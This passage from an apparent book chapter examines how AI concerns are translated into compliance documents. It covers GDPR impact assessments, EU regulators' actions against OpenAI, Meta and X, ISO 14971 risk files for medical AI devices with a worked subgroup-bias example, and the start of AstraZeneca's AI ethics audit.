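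Next, the company must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, this covers several of the GDPR's main rules. One is that the processing must have a lawful basis, meaning one of the regulation's six legal grounds. Consent would be doubtful here because someone who needs a flat is hardly free to refuse. The company would probably rely on its public task, or on its legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against those of the applicants. Because past tenants supplied their payment details for rent collection, the company must also show that training a model is compatible with that purpose.

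Data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data it needs, can change the design. If the supplier wants applicants' bank transactions, the privacy officer can ask for a version of the model trained without them. If that version predicts arrears just as well, the company cannot justify collecting the transactions.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and that a company makes solely by automated means. It allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so companies can no longer argue that such a score merely informs a human decision. The housing company therefore can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever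 the system recommends. It would need one of the exceptions, and it would generally have to let rejected applicants contest the result and have a person reconsider it.

Finally, the company lists the risks to applicants and a measure against each one. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to respond, which it can extend by six, and it may forbid the processing. The power to forbid processing is an example of what a compliance routine can add to an AI principle.

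| Concern about the housing system | Where it fits in the assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses data without a good reason | Lawful basis and purpose | Kept |
| The company collects too much | Data minimisation | Kept |
| A machine alone rejects applicants | Automated decisions | Kept, with a right to contest added |
| Some groups do worse than others | Risks to rights and freedoms, with no set test | Narrowed |
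| The prediction about a person is wrong | Accuracy and the right to correction | Narrowed |
| The system affects people whose data the company doesn't hold | None | Dropped |
| The company should not allocate flats this way at all | Necessity, judged against the company's own purpose | Narrowed |

### Concerns that fit the form badly

The housing model might give worse scores to applicants from districts where many immigrants live. The rights and freedoms in Article 35 include freedom from discrimination, so a careful assessor could record this as a risk. But the article doesn't require the company to compare groups or set a limit on the difference between them. If every applicant's data is accurate, relevant and lawfully collected, the company could answer all the usual data protection questions even though people from those districts wait longer for a flat. Measuring the difference directly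 would bring back the conflict between fairness testing and privacy, because the GDPR protects data on ethnicity especially strictly.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct mistakes. These rules work well for a wrong date of birth but are harder to apply to inferences. If a system gives a freelance musician a 40% chance of missing a payment, the prediction isn't false in the same way, even if the musician never misses one. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance.

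Chatbots can also invent facts about people. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions a complaint to the Polish authority about a biography that ChatGPT made up, and another in Austria about accuracy. These complaints fit the GDPR better than disputes over predictions do, because they concern facts that can be checked.

The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes, even someone who only wrote to a friend whose AI agent reads the messages. But some families may not apply for housing because they have heard that the AI screening system rejects people like them, and the company then holds no data about them. Article 35 requires the company to assess risks to "data subjects", which doesn't include these families.

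The privacy officer can use the necessity test to ask whether the system should exist. A rent guarantee or an earlier conversation with tenants might prevent arrears without any scoring. But the company both chooses the purpose and judges what is necessary to achieve it. If it defines the purpose as predicting arrears before allocating flats, a prediction system is almost automatically necessary. Under the GDPR, companies should seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but they don't have to publish the assessment, so applicants may never learn how the company judged necessity.

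### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of the gaps by requiring certain organisations to write a second document, a fundamental rights impact assessment, before they first use a high-risk AI system. This requirement, in Article 27, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

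Because the housing company provides a public service, it would have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment would describe how, for how long and how often the company will use the system, which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm it might do them. It would also cover human oversight, plans for when something goes wrong, and how people can complain. Where the company has already met one of these requirements in its data protection impact assessment, the new assessment complements it. Privacy staff are therefore likely to write both.

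The most useful addition is the reference to groups, which gives the company a reason to consider the immigrant districts and the families who don't apply. The company must also report the results to the authority that supervises AI products, whereas most data protection impact assessments stay in a company's files. But the authority doesn't have to approve the results, and the listed questions are written for a company that has already decided to use the system. The duty doesn't yet apply, so nobody knows whether companies will use it to reconsider a system or only add a page to their privacy form.

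### How compliance documents become the meaning of the law

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, developed the theory of legal endogeneity from employment discrimination law, in articles from the 1990s onwards and in her book *Working Law* (2016). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but gave them little guidance on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers worked out what compliance would involve by writing anti-discrimination policies, appointing equal opportunity officers and setting up internal grievance procedures. They also told employers that grievance procedures would protect them in court, though judges had so far given that idea little support.

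As these structures spread, people came to expect them of any responsible employer. Lawyers pointed to them in litigation, and judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman argues that organisations thereby helped to shape the law that governed them. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on more than a thousand federal court opinions in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) and found that judges deferred to such structures more over time.

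The US Supreme Court gave grievance procedures a legal role in two 1998 harassment cases. An employer can defend itself against some claims about a supervisor's conduct by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. An employee who didn't use the company's procedure because they distrusted it may therefore lose the case.

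Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, extended the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws also contain broad terms, such as "reasonable" security and privacy by design, and leave companies to work out the details. Waldman describes how privacy staff, lawyers and software suppliers turn these terms into policies, training, records and assessment forms. An engineer can complete a form without considering whether the product respects anyone's privacy. Waldman argues that regulators and courts may then accept the documents as proof of compliance.

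Facebook's case partly supports this. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the company had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The assessment for the two years to February 2017 found the company's privacy controls effective and did not reveal that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had by then obtained the data of millions of users. The favourable assessment did not protect Facebook from the regulator, which fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

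### Privacy officers with room to act

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest corporate practices in the United States, where the law was patchy, and in Germany, where it was strict. Leading privacy officers in both countries held senior positions, had a say in strategy, and worked with staff inside the business units who could raise concerns while engineers were still designing a product. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant meeting detailed legal requirements, and the people who did it had less influence.

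They attribute the American results to broad legal standards and outside pressure. The Federal Trade Commission could punish practices it considered unfair or deceptive without giving companies a detailed checklist, and new laws required companies to disclose data breaches. Privacy officers could use the uncertainty about what the law required to ask what customers would reasonably expect, and executives had reason to listen.

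Bamberger and Mulligan probably disagree with Waldman partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan relied heavily on leading privacy officers, who had an interest in describing their influence favourably. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman also interviewed engineers and product staff and found that the officers' broad view of privacy rarely reached them.

The accounts also differ on vague law. Edelman and Waldman think it lets companies define compliance in their own favour, while Bamberger and Mulligan think it gave good privacy officers their influence. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends largely on whether someone outside the company is likely to intervene. Data protection authorities have now acted against enough AI companies to make intervention a real possibility.

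### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on the condition that OpenAI took corrective measures, including publishing a privacy policy (Chiara 2025). According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks.

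These changes meet the test of substance, because the regulator demanded them and users could see the results. They all concerned data protection, so the case did not cover other issues, such as ChatGPT's effects on schools or jobs.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to the authority, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before starting, had not informed people properly, and had no system to check users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to run an information campaign the authority had ordered earlier.

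On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the Garante's whole decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The court ruled that, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

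The Garante had argued that the rule applied only to continuing violations and that the authority could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction, reasoning that judges would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority was competent, although competence has to be settled first. It also noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The court did not address whether OpenAI broke the law.

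*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, disputes the reasoning and questions whether the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland. If it can't, there may be no authority able to punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. The commentary adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could defeat all the pending cases by opening an office in one EU country. The court's rule is easier to apply than the Garante's, but the court didn't explain how Ireland could take over a case about conduct that had already ended. The Garante Privacy's page for the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now carries only a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the text of the decision.

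The court decided the case on where OpenAI had its European office. It didn't accept the company's internal procedures as proof of compliance, so the outcome is not an example of legal endogeneity in Edelman's sense. The court also noted that national authorities other than the lead one can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. An urgent order of this kind had led to changes in ChatGPT in 2023, whereas the fine never took effect.

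### Changes without a lasting fine

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch, and the regulator tries to influence the design. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* says the regulator dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The regulator's observations on AI come under headings taken from data protection: transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no separate heading for discrimination.

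Some of these discussions have had large effects. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the company resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an improved way to object, and technical measures that included removing identifying details from the data. The intervention changed how Meta used the posts but didn't stop the company from training on them.

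In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to permanently suspend its use of the posts it had processed over about three months that year. The regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok in April 2025. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that in November 2026 X suspended training on information about other people that its new agent, Grok Bot, had gathered.

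The regulator's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained when users connected an agent to their email or messaging accounts. After the regulator objected, the companies committed not to do so. The regulator was concerned partly about the people at the other end of the conversation, who probably wouldn't know that an agent was reading their messages.

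This case is awkward for Bamberger and Mulligan's argument. The GDPR requires companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale to appoint data protection officers, and global technology companies have large privacy departments. Yet they planned to train on private messages until a regulator intervened. The officers may have objected and lost, or may have helped the regulator's view prevail, but their discretion alone evidently wasn't enough to change the plans. The case better supports the part of the argument that stresses outside pressure.

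The statement doesn't name the companies or include the commitments, so outsiders can't check them. Private negotiation also gives companies a chance to shape what the regulator considers acceptable. That is closer to the process Edelman described than anything in the Italian judgment, although here the regulator firmly opposed the companies' plans.

A Belgian decision shows how company practice can enter a legal test. On 17 November 2026, the Autorité de protection des données' *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* announced an order against an app for creating chatbots. The authority found that the company's legitimate interests allowed it to train its model on ordinary conversations, partly because it had safeguards in place and users could reasonably expect such training. But people expect training partly because AI companies already do it, so an industry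 habit may make the next use easier to justify.

The authority didn't extend this reasoning to conversations about matters such as health, sexual orientation or religion. Using these requires explicit consent, which the company had not obtained. It has four months to ask for that consent or find a way to keep such conversations out of training, after which it would owe up to €2,000 for each day of delay. The company may go on training its model, but this requirement constrains the product.

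Regulators can also stop a system. Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also provisionally restricted data processing by the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of people (Garante Privacy, 2026). In both cases, data protection law let the authority act quickly against a foreign company.

Such interventions are rare compared with the number of AI products. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases of all kinds in the European Economic Area ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to figures cited in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Fines don't capture every intervention, as the Irish cases show, but the low rate means that many companies can expect that no outsider will read their impact assessments.

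When an authority does investigate, it may treat the assessment as a legal duty in itself. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company that runs Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the violations included a late data protection impact assessment, weak protection for children and problems with age checks. It is much easier to prove that an assessment was late than that it was poor, and completing it on time would not necessarily have made the service safer for children.

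## Medical devices: AI concerns entered in the safety risk file

Medical devices generally go through an outside check before they go on sale, whereas European privacy regulators usually look at an AI product after its launch, if at all. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease usually counts as a medical device, so in the United States its maker generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation appointed by a member state to assess products.

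*AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) reports that the FDA had authorised 692 devices that use AI by July 2023, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. Regulators wrote most device rules before AI was common, so makers put AI concerns through the procedure they already used for pumps and scanners. Mittelstadt found that the AI field lacks a patient whose health everyone is supposed to protect, and device makers come closer to having one than most AI developers do.

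### From hazard to residual risk

The central document is the risk file, in which a maker lists a product's hazards, estimates each risk, and shows how it reduced and accepted that risk. Makers usually follow ISO 14971, a standard that regulators around the world recognise. The current edition (ISO, 2019) covers software as well as physical devices.

Suppose a company sells an app that family doctors use to photograph moles. The app labels each mole as suspicious or harmless.

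The company starts by identifying hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives the standard's examples, which include chemicals, electricity, radiation and incorrect information. Many makers find the last one confusing because wrong information can't injure anyone directly. The standard addresses this by separating the hazard from the hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to it. For the app, the hazard is a wrong label, the hazardous situation is a doctor seeing "harmless" on a melanoma and sending the patient home, and the harm is the cancer spreading.

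Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* calculates the probability of harm as p1 × p2, where p1 is the probability of an error, such as a missed cancer, and p2 is the probability that the error leads to harm. The second probability depends on how the disease develops and whether another doctor notices the error in time.

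Risk combines this probability with the severity of the harm. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* multiplies the two, which requires a number for severity. Companies can also sort probability and severity into categories and use a grid in which, for example, a "remote" chance of a "critical" injury is acceptable but an "occasional" one is not. ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so each company sets its own criteria in a risk management plan and compares each risk with them.

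If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it, and the standard ranks the methods. Changing the design comes first, for example by retraining the app on more photographs. Protective measures come next, such as making the app reject blurred pictures. Warnings and training for users come last. The company must check that each measure works and hasn't created a new hazard. For example, an app that rejects too many photographs could delay a diagnosis.

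The risk that remains is the residual risk. A company can accept a residual risk above its limit if it shows that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. It then judges all the remaining risks together, writes a report, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* notes that the standard leaves the details of these steps to the manufacturer. The company makes these choices first, and a notified body or the FDA may then question them.

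### What counts as harm

What goes in the file depends on how the standard defines harm. Johner Institute quotes the definition as "injury or damage to the health of people", and the standard also counts damage to property and the environment. The 2019 edition removed the requirement that harm to health be physical, a change Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls subtle but very important. Manufacturers can now record severe anxiety after a false cancer alarm as a harm.

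The definition does not mention unfairness, opacity or loss of autonomy. A company can enter them only as causes of an injury.

The risk file covers unfairness if the app misses more cancers in one group of patients and those patients become sicker as a result, but not if the app is equally accurate for everyone and only private clinics can afford it. It covers opacity if doctors follow a wrong label because they can't tell when the app is likely to be wrong. If the label is right, a patient who wants to know the reason for it has not been harmed in the standard's sense. A patient who would have preferred a doctor to examine the mole without software has lost some control over their care, but the file covers that loss only if it damages the patient's health.

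This narrowing has advantages. Injury is much easier to define than fairness, and the company has to estimate how often it happens and do something about it, which few AI principles require.

The definition also makes it attractive to narrow a device's intended use, which is a questionable solution. The company writes the intended use, so if the app works badly on dark skin, it can state that doctors should use the app only on light skin. It must still consider foreseeable misuse, but the risk in the file falls. Patients with dark skin then have no app, and their cancers may be found later than other people's. Because the company has not injured them, the file will probably record the restriction as a successful control.

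### A classifier that passes on average

Averages can hide unfairness even when the unfairness clearly causes injury. Suppose the app detects 95% of skin cancers in a group that makes up 90% of patients, and 80% in the other 10%. The company requires a detection rate of at least 90%. The app's overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%, so it passes.

The company has also decided to accept serious harm from missed cancers in no more than 2% of patients with skin cancer. It estimates that 30% of missed cancers lead to such harm. All these numbers are invented, and the table applies them to 1,000 patients with skin cancer.

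| | Larger group | Smaller group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with skin cancer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers detected | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Cancers missed | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |
| Probability of serious harm (p1 × p2) | 1.5% | 6% | 1.95% |

The app meets both limits on average but fails both for the smaller group. Those patients have 10% of the cancers but 31% of the missed ones, and their risk of serious harm is four times as high as everyone else's. The gap shows up only if the risk file requires results by group. ISO 14971 doesn't explicitly require this, so a company could complete every step correctly without calculating the middle column.

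Requiring results by group might not be enough. If the company tested the app on 300 cancers, about 30 would come from the smaller group. If the app detected 24 of those, its detection rate would be 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. A company that wanted to dismiss the gap could accurately say that the evidence was weak. Collecting more cases from the smaller group would fix this, but it costs money and takes time.

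In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology algorithms on 656 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The algorithms did substantially worse than their developers had reported, particularly on dark skin.

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light and an algorithm to help family doctors assess skin lesions. Melanoma is rare in some groups in the US population, so the company's studies included few cases from them. The FDA therefore required the company to keep testing the device in those groups after it went on sale. Doctors could use it before the results were in, so the requirement protects later patients more than the first ones. Even so, the FDA turned a concern about fairness into a test the company has to run, which a published principle could not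 have done.

### Bias as a hazard

Two documents have made it harder for a company to overlook such gaps. The American association for medical instrumentation published AAMI 34971 in 2022 to explain how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. The FDA recognised it as a consensus standard, and the British standards body published its own version in 2023. Hill describes it as a detailed recipe for handling risk in AI software.

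AAMI 34971 lists categories of things that can go wrong, which a company can work through when identifying hazards. The data quality category covers incorrect, incomplete and subjective data. The bias category includes selection bias, in which the training data do not represent the patients, and proxy variables, which stand in for something the developers could not measure directly. The privacy and security category includes bias that results from privacy protection, a conflict that also caused difficulty in the technology companies' reviews.

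The last category is overtrust. The company considers whether users might rely on the device too much, for instance because they are busy or lack confidence in their own judgement. AI principles usually treat human oversight as a safeguard, but the risk file treats the doctor who is supposed to catch the app's mistakes as a possible cause of harm. This gives the company a reason to test how doctors behave with the app, which a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't provide.

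AAMI 34971 follows the ISO procedure and keeps its definition of harm. Manufacturers therefore record bias in the file as a hazard, and it matters to the extent that it could damage someone's health.

The other document is *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten guiding principles for people who build and test devices. The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA published it in October 2021. Several of the principles could determine whether the gap in the example is found. Study participants and data should represent the patients the device is meant for. Training data should be independent of test data. Developers should test the device under clinically relevant conditions, assess how the human and the AI perform together, and monitor models after release.

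The point about independent data addresses a common weakness in AI research. Developers often have too few labelled images, so they split one collection into parts, train on some, test on the rest, and repeat with different parts. Hill explains that the test images still come from the same source as the training images, for example the same hospitals and scanners. He cites a systematic review by Borchert and colleagues, which found much lower accuracy in studies that tested models on independent data, particularly when the patients came from the general community.

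Hill also warns that it isn't always clear how a company can show it has followed the ten principles. The principles don't specify how many patients from each group a study needs or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A company can satisfy "representative" with a test set that matches a smaller group's 10% share of the population, yet have only 30 cases from that group to judge by.

### Approving changes in advance

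The ISO procedure suits products that stay the same. Traditionally, a company finishes its software, freezes it, tests it and submits it to the regulator, and a significant update needs another review. Hill points out that software that keeps learning from new patients doesn't fit this model, because it may get worse after approval. The problem is milder for AI devices that don't keep learning, but their makers may still want to retrain them every few months. A new submission each time would be slow and expensive, so a company might reasonably leave a known weakness in place.

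In 2019, the FDA suggested a solution called a predetermined change control plan, in which the company tells the FDA in advance which changes it intends to make. Congress explicitly authorised these plans in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

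The maker of the skin-cancer app could use such a plan to add photographs from new clinics twice a year. The protocol would specify where the photographs come from, which test images the developers must never train on, and the minimum detection rate for each group of patients. If an updated version fell below the minimum for any group, the company would keep the old one. A change outside the plan, such as offering the app directly to patients at home, would normally need a new review.

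The device manufacturer proposes its own thresholds, as AI developers do in their frontier safety frameworks. But the FDA can reject a change control plan before the manufacturer relies on it, whereas Anthropic needed nobody's approval for its threshold.

The plans also partly solve the problem of companies testing only at launch, because every planned update triggers the tests again. But they are optional and cover only changes the company makes itself. If clinics buy new cameras or start seeing different patients, the app's accuracy can fall even if the software hasn't changed. A company that builds its device on another firm's general-purpose model may also struggle to describe changes the supplier hasn't announced.

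The EU AI Act similarly allows a system that continues to learn to change without a new assessment, if its maker specified the changes at the first one. European makers have little guidance on how to do this. Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* and found that change management, bias, data quality and explainability are among the areas that most conspicuously lack accepted standards. Meeting a harmonised standard gives a product a presumption of conformity with EU law, but no such standard yet exists specifically for AI medical devices. Some companies use the FDA's guidance to work through the European process.

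### What the public can see

Risk files are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many include results by group. But the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision for most devices, and several research teams have reviewed these summaries.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared between 1995 and 2023. Of the device summaries, 95.5% contained no demographic information about the patients and 46.7% didn't give the study design.

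Windecker, Baj and colleagues, in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), looked at 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505, while the documents for another 218 stated that the company had not done one. Of the 505 devices with a study, 28.7% had sex-specific data (about 16% of all 903) and 23.2% addressed age groups (about 13% of all 903).

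*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% didn't give the patients' ages. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that 17 of 130 devices had a public document showing that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

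The four findings are not independent, because the studies cover many of the same devices. The studies also counted different things. A summary can report that 12% of participants were Black without reporting how well the device worked for them, so a count of devices with demographic information probably overstates the number with results by group. Their definitions also differed, since Muralidharan and colleagues found ages for about 18% of the devices, while Lin and colleagues found demographic information of any kind for less than 5%. But every team found that most summaries lacked the information a doctor would need to notice a gap like the one in the example.

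A company may have run the test even if its public summary omits the figure. The summaries are short, and FDA reviewers may have seen unpublished results. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies analyse performance by subgroup and describe their models more fully in public summaries, so its reviewers evidently consider subgroup performance relevant. Doctors and hospitals still have to choose between products without that information.

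The FDA's usual route to market may also preserve old gaps in testing. Most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nobody tested how well the older device worked for different patient groups, the comparison doesn't by itself give the new maker a reason to do so.

Europeans can see even less, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most AI software. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documents for 14 AI radiology products with European certificates on how much they disclosed about matters such as training data, ethical considerations and limits on use. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and the documents rarely warned users about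 bias.

### Who thinks of the hazards

A risk file contains the hazards that its writers thought of, so developers' attitudes matter. Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 developers of predictive health care software in the United States for *Not in my AI* (2023). Some recognised that their design decisions could create hazards and felt responsible for reducing them. Others distanced themselves from any harm the software might do. A number were unsure how much an individual could or should do inside a company. The researchers concluded that rules that rely on developers to recognise and reduce harm may have limited success unless developers get training and clear guidance about their responsibilities.

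Disagreement about bias goes beyond developers. Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023) interviewed developers, data scientists, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*. Most thought bias was a problem, but a few denied it, and some believed the benefits of AI outweighed it. They also disagreed about who should fix it and whether developers should use information such as ethnicity to do so.

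Neither study followed a risk file through a company, and some of the software may not have been regulated as a medical device. They still help explain why a checklist like the one in AAMI 34971 could make a difference. If the company uses the list, a developer who considers bias someone else's problem still has to write something about it. The list can't supply the staff and support that Deng and colleagues found missing in regulated organisations.

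### Devices under the amended EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a medical device with AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing from the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that only a narrow category of devices that manufacturers can self-certify can fall outside this rule.

Device makers can fit much of the work the EU AI Act requires into their existing paperwork. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024) explain in *Navigating the EU AI Act* that a maker can keep a single technical file and add the Act's quality management duties to its existing system. The risk file changes most, because risk management under the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and makers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A maker would therefore have to consider some forms of unfairness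 that injure nobody, which ISO 14971 leaves out.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps medical devices subject to the requirements for high-risk AI but delays them by a year, to 2 August 2028. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This rule is sensible for a scanner that stays the same for ten years, but for software it could reward a company for putting off a major improvement.

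The amendment also helps companies measure gaps between groups. The original Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also lets makers of high-risk systems use the permission while they prepare for the 2028 deadline.

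By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a requirement of the Act. It can then limit that requirement, as long as overall protection does not fall. Officials will have to compare the two sets of rules item by item and decide which AI concerns existing device procedures already handle. The case for equivalence looks strong for accuracy but weak for discrimination that causes no injury.

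MedTech Europe, the industry association, had asked for all AI requirements to go through device law alone. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026), written on the day of the political agreement in May, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements, so adding the Act brings complexity and delays for patients without raising the standard. The European Parliament supported the request, but the member states' position prevailed. Machinery makers did get such an arrangement, which DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. That is a trade association's upper figure, and device makers should avoid some of the duplication because they can use a shared technical file and quality system.

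The debate has moved to the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law, which would take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope. In July 2026 organisations representing doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumers published an open letter against this. CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), the version from the European doctors' committee, lists the safeguards they expect to lose, including protection against overreliance on AI, checks of training data for bias, and protection of fundamental rights. The organisations argue that device law contains no basis for protecting fundamental rights or for the duties of hospitals and other users of AI. This is a strong objection to some manufacturers' claim that the two sets of rules are duplicates.

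The critics are on weaker ground in assuming that every other safeguard would be diluted. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said after the May agreement that developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because the EU would have transferred them into device law. That depends on how the law is worded. The German Medical Association (2026) objects that under the Commission's proposal, future device rules would only have to take the Act's duties "into account", which would permit weaker ones. It also wants devices to stay under the Act until the replacement rules are in force. To avoid a gap for machinery, the July amendment requires the Commission to write the main requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law by August 2028, and the doctors are asking for similar certainty.

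On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has a commercial interest in independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so companies preparing for August 2028 don't yet know which law will require them to look for bias.

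## Drug companies: AI principles inside quality management

Drug companies, like device makers, answer to inspectors who can stop their products. They do so through a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a maker controls design, production, changes and complaints. In a tablet factory, staff follow written instructions for each step, record every batch and investigate each departure from the instructions, known as a deviation. A quality unit then decides whether the batch may leave. Companies apply similar discipline to clinical trial data and reports of side effects. A drug company that adopts AI principles therefore has more procedures to attach them to than almost any other business, so translating the principles into existing routines should be at least as likely to work here as elsewhere.

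The best-documented case is AstraZeneca, which has more than 76,000 employees. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes how the company put its AI principles into practice. The two Oxford researchers observed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles instead of the law. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

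### AstraZeneca's five principles

AstraZeneca's board published its principles in November 2020, after consulting executives, developers and outside academics for more than six months. Under them, the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The company already used AI to suggest new drug candidates, analyse medical images and pick out the most urgent reports of side effects.

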